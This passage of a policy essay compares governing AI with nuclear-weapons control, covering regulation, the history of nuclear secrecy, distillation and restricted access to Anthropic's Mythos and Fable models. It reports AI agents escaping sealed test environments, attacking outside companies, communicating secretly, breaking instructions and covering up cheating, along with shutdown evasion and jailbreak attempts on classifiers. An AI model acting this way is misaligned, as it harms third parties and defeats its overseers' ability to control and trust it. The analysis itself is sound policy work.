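Amodei thinks the best analogy for now is to cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if someone designs or uses them badly. He wants regulation modelled on agencies such as the US Federal Aviation Administration, with the government able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails safety tests. He adds that the most powerful systems may come, "perhaps relatively soon", to look less like aircraft and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials". They would then threaten humanity and not just public safety, and governments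 might need more aggressive measures than those he proposes. He does not say what those measures would be, and he warns against getting ahead of the evidence.

A footnote gives severe biological risks as one example of what might justify them. These risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and a catastrophe could be far worse. Elsewhere in the essay he compares AI with nuclear weapons without this condition, but there he is writing about AI's effect on the balance of power between countries.

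Daalder therefore overstates Amodei's position when he writes that Amodei already calls the technology comparably dangerous. Amodei's testimony supports only the claim that AI may "soon" be as dangerous. He also does not conclude that the state should own it. He worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, and wants checks on both. *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he prefers joint governance to control by government alone. Amodei has a financial interest in that position, since he would lose his company if it were nationalised.

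### How large is the danger?

An AI model would have to be extremely dangerous to match nuclear weapons. According to Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn calculated that a nuclear exchange with the Soviet Union might kill as many as 160 million Americans. Ackerman, who is hostile to Anthropic, says the company's draft AI bill would have regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing $1 billion of damage. A threshold of 50 casualties suits a technology as dangerous as an airliner, and a model could cross it while being far less dangerous than nuclear weapons.

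**Cyberattacks** are the best-established danger. Amodei says that Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic at first withheld from the public, showed that frontier models could disrupt banks, critical infrastructure and national security. Anthropic later released a version with safeguards, called Fable, and someone apparently found a way past them soon afterwards. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. According to Stratechery, many of the facts are disputed. Even in the government's view, the capability might cause serious damage, but nobody had used it to do anything like destroy a city.

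A disease engineered as a weapon could plausibly kill as many people as a nuclear war. Smith imagines a teenager who gets past an AI agent's safeguards and has it design a lethal virus that spreads for a long time before symptoms appear. In this scenario, the agent also finds a laboratory that mails the teenager a sample. The case is hypothetical, and Amodei also presents biological risk as something that "may soon follow". In June 2025, Horowitz and Kahn considered it uncertain whether AI would give unskilled people the knowledge to make such weapons.

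New evidence that AI systems can escape human control emerged in 2026. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic checked its own records. Daalder reports that Anthropic found its models had broken out of a sealed environment three times and attacked the working systems of companies unconnected with the tests. In Australia, an AI agent broke into a government healthcare website, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. Common Dreams' *No World Leader Wants to Push the Nuclear Button* reports that Anthropic's prospectus for investors lists models that evade shutdown orders or deceive their creators among its risks.

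These incidents show that two leading developers failed to contain their own systems, and that Anthropic did not notice until it reviewed its records. They do not show that an AI system could kill large numbers of people or resist a determined attempt to shut it down. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a sceptical essay, finds little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face case acted of their own volition. But it still takes the case seriously because the agents communicated secretly, broke instructions and covered up cheating, and because software can do terrible damage without any wishes of its own.

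Some researchers expect much worse. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of this happening within a decade above 10 per cent. A 10 per cent chance of killing eight billion people means an expected loss of 800 million lives. Even a 1 per cent chance would mean 80 million, so the estimates could be much too high and the danger would still be comparable to nuclear war. But the estimates are personal judgements, not based on any record of past cases, and the Breakthrough Journal essay reasonably asks for the steps by which a catastrophe would happen. The speed of progress makes the forecasts harder to dismiss. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved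 the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and the community behind the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof. Days after the proof's release, Meta's chief AI officer warned that people might lose control of systems able to improve themselves, as Common Dreams reports.

The claim that AI may soon be able to do harm on the nuclear scale is therefore credible enough for governments to prepare for that possibility, though the evidence does not establish that AI can do such harm already.

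### The objection that AI is not a weapon

Horowitz and Kahn reject the comparison because they see AI as "not a weapon at all". They expect most of its uses to be commercial, and many of its military uses to be in helping people make decisions. AI might make it easier for a country to build weapons of mass destruction, but so would training more physicists, and governments do not regulate doctorates like weapons.

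AI misuse also usually takes several steps. A user must want to do harm, get past the model's safeguards, and then find either a computer system with an unrepaired flaw or a laboratory that will make a virus. Each step gives someone a chance to prevent the harm. A laboratory, for example, can check what its customers order. War on the Rocks contrasts this with nuclear weapons, whose effect is direct. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the journalist Derek Thompson that AI is like a factory that can produce anything, so society has to decide which of its products may go on general sale. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), prefers to compare AI with industrialisation, which had thousands of applications.

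*Today's AI Threat*, an earlier article from CISAC, Stanford's international security centre, likens AI to nuclear winter, the uncertain chain of climate and food failures that might follow a nuclear war, because AI disrupts social systems gradually, through disinformation for example. Such harm can be very large, but a government could not prevent it by guarding one object, as it guards a warhead.

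Smith answers that AI agents are shortening the chain, because an agent can carry out many of the steps of a harmful act itself, whereas a chatbot could only explain them. He concedes that societies allow people to own some machines that can kill a crowd, such as cars, because the economy depends on them. But he suspects that governments have not regulated agents as weapons mainly because nobody has yet used one for a major attack.

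Loss of control is a more serious problem for the objection, because it can cause harm without a malicious user. Rules about who may buy a model would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since the harm came from the developer's decision to build and run the system. The attack still had to pass through other technology, so better-defended computers might have stopped it. But if the danger can arise on the developer's premises, a government that waits until a model goes on sale may act too late.

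Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI has no clear threshold at which nuclear-style control should begin. AI becomes more useful by degrees, whereas a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even an old, crude weapon changes how other countries treat its owner. They allow that superintelligence might create a sudden, lasting advantage, but call the idea ambiguous and unproven. Even if a critical point exists, governments may not see it coming. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* cites American surprise at the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 and at the cheap, capable models of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

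The 1946 Act could refer to the amount of fissile material needed for a weapon, which physicists could calculate. Amodei's condition, that models come to resemble weaponizable nuclear material, has no equivalent test, so it is hard to write into law. If the state takes control too early, it takes over a tool for writing software and finding drugs. If it waits for proof of the danger, that proof may come only through a catastrophe. The lack of a clear threshold makes AI harder to govern like nuclear weapons, though no less dangerous.

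### Private decisions and public control

Governments let private companies run some very dangerous technologies, including civil nuclear power. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and public support for nuclear energy in the United States fell to 46 per cent, from 69 per cent two years earlier. That December the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to improve safety, because one company's failure had hurt all the others. Live Science recommends that AI companies do something similar. But the nuclear operators already answered to a public regulator, so the example supports private ownership under outside control, not self-regulation alone.

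A defender of the argument can reply that a reactor accident does much less harm than a nuclear war. That is true, and the larger the possible harm, the weaker any company's claim to decide alone, because the people who would die have no say in its decision and no compensation could make up for their deaths. This rules out giving a private party the final word, but a company could still own and build the system if a public body could refuse permission. The worry about relying on one person's judgement also applies to governments. War on the Rocks notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons, and that some other nuclear-armed countries involve more than one person in the decision.

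People who make this argument have said the least about its claim that state control would lower the risk. Daalder argues that public ownership would free a developer from the commercial race. But OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers would keep competing if the European Union bought Anthropic. A reader who replied to Daalder could not see how the sale would solve the problem, and preferred an agreement that included the United States and China. Daalder also says that governments fear falling behind as much as companies do, so a state-owned laboratory might work under the same pressure. Its test environments would be no more secure unless the new owner also spent more money or time on containment. Patel thinks neither private companies nor the Pentagon would be ideal stewards of superintelligence, and a government could also abuse the power it had taken over.

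The nuclear record is only partly reassuring. State ownership kept the bomb out of private hands, but governments went on to build tens of thousands of warheads. By Daalder's own account, the stability that followed came more from fear of mutual destruction than from wise institutions, and it nearly failed more than once.

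## Secrecy: whether dangerous knowledge can be kept

The United States hoped that secrecy would stop other governments from building nuclear bombs. Congress wrote that secrecy into law in 1946. The Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later, but the United States was keeping several kinds of secrets, and some lasted much longer than others. A government or company can try to hide that a technology is possible, how to make it, the finished object, or what its makers are doing with it.

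### That it can be done

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis to England, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If one splitting atom released particles that split two more, the process could multiply until it gave off enormous energy. He did not yet know of an element that would behave this way, but he patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and in 1935 proposed that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only among themselves. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, suspected that he wanted money from the patent, and found scientific secrecy alien.

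In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split uranium with neutrons. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi to keep such work quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, who did not reply. By mid-March the Paris and New York groups had found that splitting uranium releases neutrons, which a chain reaction needs. The French published at once. Fermi disliked secrecy but accepted the majority's wish to hold back the American papers. Szilard's circle then persuaded two leading British physicists, a rival laboratory in Washington and the editor of the main American physics journal to support withholding results.

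Only the French still had to agree, and they refused. Joliot believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact, and feared losing both credit and research money to whoever published first. A mistaken American press report had also convinced his team that the important facts were already out. On 22 April, about four months after the discovery of fission, *Nature* printed their estimate that each split released three to four neutrons, enough to sustain a chain reaction. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

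Physicists everywhere now knew that a bomb might be possible, but they did not know whether any country could afford to build one. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) considers the answer one of the most important secrets of the war. A government that committed too early might spend a fortune and get nothing. The United States hesitated for three years, then spent more than a hundred times as much over the next three as it had over the first three. The bombing of Hiroshima showed everyone that a bomb could be built, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately afterwards.

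When AI companies release a model commercially, customers can see what it does, and rivals learn that the result is attainable and worth paying for. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview but gave away the same kind of secret by announcing what the model could do to other people's software. A developer could keep quiet about an ability it had found in an unreleased model, and the leading developers do have stronger models than those they have released. But the ability would stay secret only until the model was released or someone talked.

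### How it is done

Szilard had more success keeping methods secret. In early 1940 he withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. He then pressed for silence about a measurement by Fermi and a student showing that carbon would work well in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague asked him to keep the result secret, and he did. German scientists made the same measurement later that year, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. Szilard also persuaded a Princeton physicist to hold back a paper in which he had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb.

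The US government declined to help. An admiral observing a meeting of its uranium committee suggested that the scientists censor themselves, and in June 1940 they did. The physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee, which withheld the sensitive ones from publication and circulated them to a few researchers. Breit expected to publish the papers eventually under their original dates, so the authors would keep the credit.

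Katja Grace studied this campaign for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may have made little difference because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons. The censorship also alerted Soviet physicists, who noticed that prominent American names had vanished from the journals. One of them concluded, as Quist recounts, that the United States had classified the field.

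#### Soviet espionage

The Soviet Union soon learned about the bomb from spies. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of Britain's secret report on the bomb, at about the time American scientists first saw the report. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist on the British team, went to Los Alamos in 1944 and supplied a very detailed account of the weapon in October 1945. One Soviet estimate put the total material supplied by spies at 10,000 typewritten pages.

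Ord reports that spying is often thought to have saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building its first bomb. The Soviet Union tested that bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test, so perfect secrecy might have delayed it until 1950 or 1951. Britain first tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Secrecy does not fully explain these gaps, since each country also needed uranium, factories and the political will to pay for them.

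Three days after the Nagasaki bombing, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the atomic bomb project meant to make clear what scientists could now discuss and what they could not. The first printing mistakenly included a sentence about a technical problem with reactors. Officials cut it from the next printing, and Soviet readers who compared the two versions learned that the problem mattered. According to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, physicists at the University of Pennsylvania started from the report, worked out more from their own knowledge, and had compiled a book by early 1946.

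#### The Nth Country Experiment

The Nth Country Experiment, which the Livermore weapons laboratory in California ran from 1964 to 1967, tested whether physicists could design a nuclear weapon without access to secrets. Its name came from the worry about which country, the "Nth", would get the bomb next. The laboratory asked two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a weapon that would matter in a small country's foreign relations. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use published literature and the laboratory's computers, but no classified information. They communicated with their supervisors only in writing, so that a supervisor's expression couldn't reveal that they were on the right track.

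The work took about three person-years. An experienced weapons designer later told the team that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. The National Security Archive (2025) published newly declassified records of the experiment, which concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon. Although the team had worked from public sources, the government classified the design, and most of the final report is still secret.

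Three people in an office reproduced, on paper, the knowledge that the wartime project had guarded most closely. But they were in the top quartile of American physics doctorates, had two decades of later publications to draw on, and knew from the start that a bomb would work. They also did not have to build one. The laboratory estimated that a plant to produce the fissile material would cost $60 million, plus about $10 million a year, and need several hundred staff. The National Security Archive still considers access to such material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

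#### Methods for building AI

Much AI know-how consists of ideas that an engineer can carry to a new employer or write down in a few pages. Ord argues that even a developer with security as good as Los Alamos's should expect its key ideas to leak between two months and two years after each breakthrough. He therefore rejects the plan to build powerful AI first and work on its safety just before the end, because rivals would be too close behind to leave time for that work.

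His estimate depends on one very successful spy service. The Soviet Union could recruit from a generation of Western communists, and as its wartime ally, the United States was openly sending it industrial information. Ord accepts that this may have been unusual, but suspects that a belief in open technology could motivate leakers today. Commercial secrets are also less well protected than those of a laboratory in the desert. *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay from Situational Awareness, cites the arrest of a Chinese national accused of taking important AI code from Google.

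Even so, someone who steals an AI method still needs a great many chips to train a model, just as someone with the Livermore design would still need plutonium to build a bomb. But companies sell chips far more freely than anyone sells plutonium.

### The finished object

Governments have protected nuclear bombs much better than bomb designs. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) notes that there are no widely publicised reports of anyone else possessing one. Bombs are heavy, and guards can count them and see if one is missing.

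A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so the owner may never notice. The copy also saves the thief nearly all the cost of training, whereas someone who steals a bomb design must still pay the full cost of making plutonium. There is little public evidence about thefts of weights. The Google case concerned code rather than a finished model, and a company that lost its weights would have little reason to announce it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sealed environment. Although this was not a theft, it is a reason to doubt that developers' defences would hold against a determined intelligence service.

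#### Copying without stealing

Customers with hosted access cannot download a model's weights, but they can collect its output. In a technique called distillation, a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and tasks, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The new model has different weights but acquires some of the same abilities. Good answers are valuable training material because they show how to work through a problem, and collecting them from a model costs far less than paying experts to write them.

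Distillation doesn't reproduce the whole model, because the copier learns only from the answers it collects. The copier also needs chips, engineers and a capable model to start from. A provider can close suspicious accounts or show less of the model's reasoning, but it sells answers, so it cannot withhold them from everyone and stay in business. Every customer of a hosted model therefore receives a sample of the ability the provider wants to protect, unlike someone who buys electricity from a reactor, who learns nothing about making plutonium.

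On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the Chinese have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both accounts may reflect interests, since Washington wants tighter controls and the companies want credit for their own research. Neither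 gives a way to measure how much of the progress came from distillation.

#### How far behind the copies are

Open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by some months but are improving quickly. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November, so anyone can now download it. A month later it led the open-weight models on an independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Before the launch, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Its predecessor had scored 33 per cent, The Next Web reported in October.

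The gap is wider if one counts the stronger models that American developers have not released. Even then, secrecy about what AI can do seems to gain a developer only months, whereas the United States was the only country with the bomb for four years. A few months can still be useful, as when Anthropic restricted access to Mythos and trusted organisations had time to repair weaknesses in their software before models with weaker safeguards could find them. Such a delay would help much less against a danger with no quick repair, such as an engineered virus.

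### When the state silences private researchers

The physicists of 1940 censored themselves, and the staff of the Manhattan Project had agreed to keep secrets. A rule that classified AI research the way the 1946 Act classified nuclear research would also bind people who had made no such promise. American courts have considered only once whether the government can impose secrecy about nuclear weapons on such people.

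In 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, used interviews and public sources to write an account of how the hydrogen bomb works. To stop *The Progressive* from printing it, the government asked a court for a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance. American courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. The Supreme Court had already refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

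In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, the judge, Warren (1979), granted a preliminary injunction against a magazine article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build a bomb sooner, though it was not a do-it-yourself guide, since the work takes a large industry and many scientists. He distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers, which described past events, because this article explained a working weapon and the Atomic Energy Act expressly forbade its disclosure. His main reason was what he called the "disparity of risk". A later court could correct a mistaken injunction, but nobody could reverse the nuclear war that might follow from publication.

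The injunction could not keep the secret once several people outside the government had worked it out. It held for only a few months, until another newspaper published the essential information, and The Progressive ran the article in its November issue. Still, secrecy had not failed completely. Warren pointed out that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb some 26 years after the first American test.

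#### The cryptography precedent

Cryptography, the science of codes, resembles AI more closely because both consist largely of mathematics and software and have a huge civilian market. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency, America's code-breaking service, warned that academics who published research on codes might be breaking export law. By the early 1990s the government was treating encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, would have had to register as an arms dealer and get a licence before posting his encryption program online.

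Bernstein sued, and a district court agreed that the licensing rule was a prior restraint on his speech. The government loosened its controls, and the case never reached the Supreme Court. Officials had few other ways to contain strong encryption, because banks and shops needed it, foreign programmers could write it, and an ordinary computer could run it. Open-weight models spread in much the same way. Training a new frontier model is different, because a government may be able to control the chips it requires even if it cannot suppress the ideas.

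#### Could Congress classify AI research?

Mark and Scher favour classification, but think it would be hard to defend in court. No existing law authorises it, so Congress would have to pass one. They expect judges to treat training algorithms as protected speech, because people write, read and discuss them. Weights are probably not protected, because nobody communicates ideas by exchanging billions of numbers that only a machine can use. If they are right, the government would find it easier to stop a company from publishing a model than a professor from publishing the method behind it.

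EFF, a digital-rights group that supported Bernstein's lawsuit, argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same free-speech concerns as the old encryption rules, though it concedes that AI also raises new questions. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

To justify a prior restraint, the government must show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Mark and Scher doubt that it could do so for AI research without hard evidence, since nobody has yet shown that AI can cause destruction on that scale. Warren's ruling suggests that a frightened judge may apply the test loosely, because helping a country build a bomb somewhat sooner is hardly immediate harm. But everyone knew that the weapon in his case worked, and a statute had been written to keep it secret. Congress could pass a similar statute for AI, but the government would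 still lack evidence that AI can cause such harm.

Secrecy about AI methods would be hard to enforce even if the courts approved it. A public trial can reveal more of the secret, so officials often deal with leaks quietly. In 2023, top-secret documents about the war in Ukraine circulated in chat rooms before the FBI arrested the man who had posted them. When nuclear secrecy failed, the shortage of bomb material still made weapons hard to build, but if AI methods leaked, the only such barrier would be the shortage of chips.

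#### Nuclear secrets from a chatbot

Congress may not need a new law to restrict what AI models reveal about building nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that a model that explained how to build one could be communicating Restricted Data, even if it had worked out the answer from public sources. The attorney general could ask a court to stop the developer, as the government did to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing.

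How a company releases a model would affect what is secret. If a hosted model contained such knowledge but a filter kept it from users, perhaps only the blocked answers would be secret. If the company published the weights, users could strip out the safeguards, so the weights themselves might be "born secret". A developer might also struggle to deny having the "reason to believe" in harm that the Act's criminal penalties require, since several companies have publicly warned that their models may pose nuclear risks.

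The argument fits the wording of the law, but its main support in court is a preliminary injunction that does not bind other judges and that no higher court reviewed. The Act also covers only nuclear information, so a model that explained how to make a virus or break into a bank would fall outside it. Zhang and Henderson themselves wonder whether information controls are the right tool. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate designed a bomb on paper from public sources. They suggest that if any chatbot user could soon do the same, governments might do better to focus on the later steps towards a weapon.

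### What the makers are doing

The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, yet most Americans first heard of it when the bomb fell on Hiroshima. Secrecy did little to hide the project from the Soviet Union, the foreign country that most wanted to copy it. Soviet intelligence had known since early 1942 that the United States was working on a bomb.

AI developers could end up in the same position. They decide how much to tell the public about tests, accidents and the models they use in-house. Outsiders know about the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three escapes because the companies disclosed them. Governments can be just as unwilling to share information. In November 2026 The Information reported that the US administration was refusing to release details of its framework for testing new models.

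Secrecy can also harm the project it is meant to protect. In 1941 the head of the American uranium committee received Britain's findings on the bomb and filed them away without showing them to his scientists. Quist judges that this, together with Breit's own secretiveness, probably delayed the American bomb significantly. Wartime research managers also gave each person only the information he needed for his task, and one later admitted that they had probably taken the rule too far. One study that Hatz reviews draws a similar lesson for AI, that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's deliberations and the trust that cooperation requires.

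Outside safety researchers would lose the most. They need to repeat a developer's tests to check its claim that a model is safe, and some questions require studying the weights. Under a born-secret rule, a university researcher who discovered why a safeguard fails might not be allowed to tell the model's developer unless both had clearance. Restrictions on access do similar harm. EFF cites an open letter in which security experts complained that the June 2026 order against Anthropic kept defenders from using the best models to find and repair flaws.

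Publication also helps rivals, and the nuclear record offers good evidence of this. Joliot's paper prompted official research in two countries within weeks. If Fermi had published his result on carbon, German scientists might have corrected their mistake. Similarly, a paper on why an AI safeguard fails shows attackers how to get past it, and a good method for controlling a model may also make the model more useful to a competitor.

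Warren thought that what the public needs to know could be separated from what a rival wants to know. Citizens could debate nuclear policy, he wrote, without the technical details of a hydrogen bomb. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, had told the court that the country's security lay in informed public debate, not in an oppressive and ineffective system of secrecy. For AI, Warren's distinction works well for accidents and test results, which a company can usually report without revealing how it trained the model, but badly for safety research, which often depends on those details.

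Breit's committee withheld sensitive papers from the public but let a small circle of physicists read and use them, which preserved some outside criticism. Szilard had suggested paying younger scientists who gave up publication, since they had not yet established reputations. AI developers could similarly give vetted outsiders access to models and unpublished results, and let them publish after a delay. But the physicists agreed to Breit's plan as German troops were overrunning France, and most of them wanted the same side to win. AI developers compete with one another, and a company that chooses its own reviewers can exclude those most likely to find fault.

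## Restricted use: whether access to AI can be limited

Restricted use means limiting who may use a technology, or what they may do with it, whatever the public knows about it. A government can restrict use even when everyone knows how the technology works. Any chemistry student can look up the structure of morphine, but a pharmacist may sell it only to someone with a prescription. With AI, the reverse is also common. OpenAI keeps the weights of its hosted models secret but lets anyone with an account use them.

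A provider that holds a model's weights can restrict who uses it even after rivals learn the methods behind it. The restriction fails when someone gets around it or when another developer offers a comparable model without it.

### Surety and sales

The US military wants its nuclear weapons to be "safe, secure, and under positive control", a condition it calls "surety". War on the Rocks takes this definition from a Department of Defense handbook. It means that a weapon must not go off by accident, nobody may take it without permission, and only the proper authority may decide what happens to it. Guards, custody rules and coded locks serve these purposes.

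The safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, known as surety, cost the armed forces money but don't lose them customers, because a warhead can deter an attack without being used. An AI company earns money each time someone uses its model, so limiting access can reduce its revenue. When Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on sale in June 2026, it charged customers $10 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) they sent and $50 per million the model produced. War on the Rocks argues that a business built on rapid, wide distribution will struggle to prevent harm. It adds that if the models threaten humanity's existence, they should get the same surety as nuclear weapons, though it questions whether that is possible.

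However, restricting access can also be profitable. Anthropic charged two and a half times as much for Claude Mythos Preview, which only vetted organisations could use, as for Fable. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a way to make money from dangerous hacking abilities while keeping them from criminals. Restrictions conflict most with revenue when they would keep out the general public.

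A developer can keep a model in-house, vet its users, block dangerous requests, sell the public a weaker version, or remove dangerous material from the training data. Anthropic tried all but the last of these in 2026.

### Vetted users

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws and writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon and wanted defenders to repair their software first.

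Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, received access at the launch, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

Vetting did not keep unauthorised users out of Anthropic's Mythos model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum got into the model on the day it was announced and kept using it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group reportedly did not use the model for attacks, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026). David Lindner, a security executive interviewed for that article, said the breach "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access.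 Anthropic had vetted organisations, but each had its own employees, contractors and computers. The damage was still smaller than if the weights had been stolen, since a provider can close an account once it finds the intruder.

Anthropic reported that by 22 May its roughly 50 approved partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the apparent flaws that the model had rated serious. About 91 per cent were real, and 62 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated.

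Repairs came much more slowly. Anthropic had told open-source projects about 530 serious flaws, and the projects had repaired 75. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) counts flaws of every severity and lists 1,596 reported and 97 repaired. Volunteers maintain many of these projects, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

The security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he objects that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and that Anthropic expects outsiders to trust it without details. The low number of repairs partly reflects the date, since the customary 90 days for fixing a flaw before anyone publishes it had not yet passed. Publishing details of unrepaired flaws would also have helped attackers, though Schneier is right that outsiders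 could not check most of the results. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, but Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks.

The head start was therefore real, but it was short, and its value depended on how fast people could repair software. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that, in tests by the same British institute, leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking tasks.

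### One model sold in two versions

On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. It estimated that a major attack on most of these new partners could affect more than 100 million people. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools, and that no developer, to Anthropic's knowledge, yet had safeguards strong enough for a public release.

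A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and said its safeguards were now strong enough. It had been working on them for months, so the change may have been less sudden than it looked. But Anthropic itself decided when the safeguards were ready, and it stood to profit from the release.

Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. In Fable, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or signs of distillation. When a classifier detects one, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead, and the user is told. Approved cybersecurity users get Mythos, without the cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic says the classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

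Filters work well against casual misusers. One outside tester sent Fable direct requests for help with cyberattacks, some disguised with any of 30 publicly known tricks, and Fable complied with none. Other outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request, and did not find one. However, the British institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks preventing every jailbreak is probably impossible, so it tries to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough to catch. To help catch them, it keeps records of all use for 30 days.

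A filter can also fail by blocking legitimate work. Anthropic sent most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker model because it no longer trusted a narrow filter against biological weapons. In one of its tests, researchers asked models to predict how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a harmless virus used to carry gene therapies into cells. Anthropic's new models did this better than specialised ones, but the same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus. By September, Anthropic had reduced false alarms in Fable 5.1, but the filters still blocked some harmless requests.

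In August Anthropic added a third arrangement, which gives customers some of the model's results without letting them question it directly. A company can have Mythos scan its code and receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but it cannot ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that most of the risk comes from users who can steer the model themselves. The arrangement works for customers who want repairs but not for researchers who need to explore.

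Anthropic kept the split between Fable and Mythos when it released version 5.2 of both in November. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists can now apply for the restricted version too. The arrangement partly answers the objection that restricting a frontier model would also restrict its peaceful uses, because the public gets nearly everything except the most dangerous subjects. But the filters are separate systems, so anyone who stole the weights would have the full model.

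### Removing dangerous material from training

Vetting and filtering work only while the provider runs the model. Moonshot publishes its model's weights, so it needed a restriction that would stay in the weights. It removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and from the practice tasks used later in training, while trying to keep the model's general coding skill.

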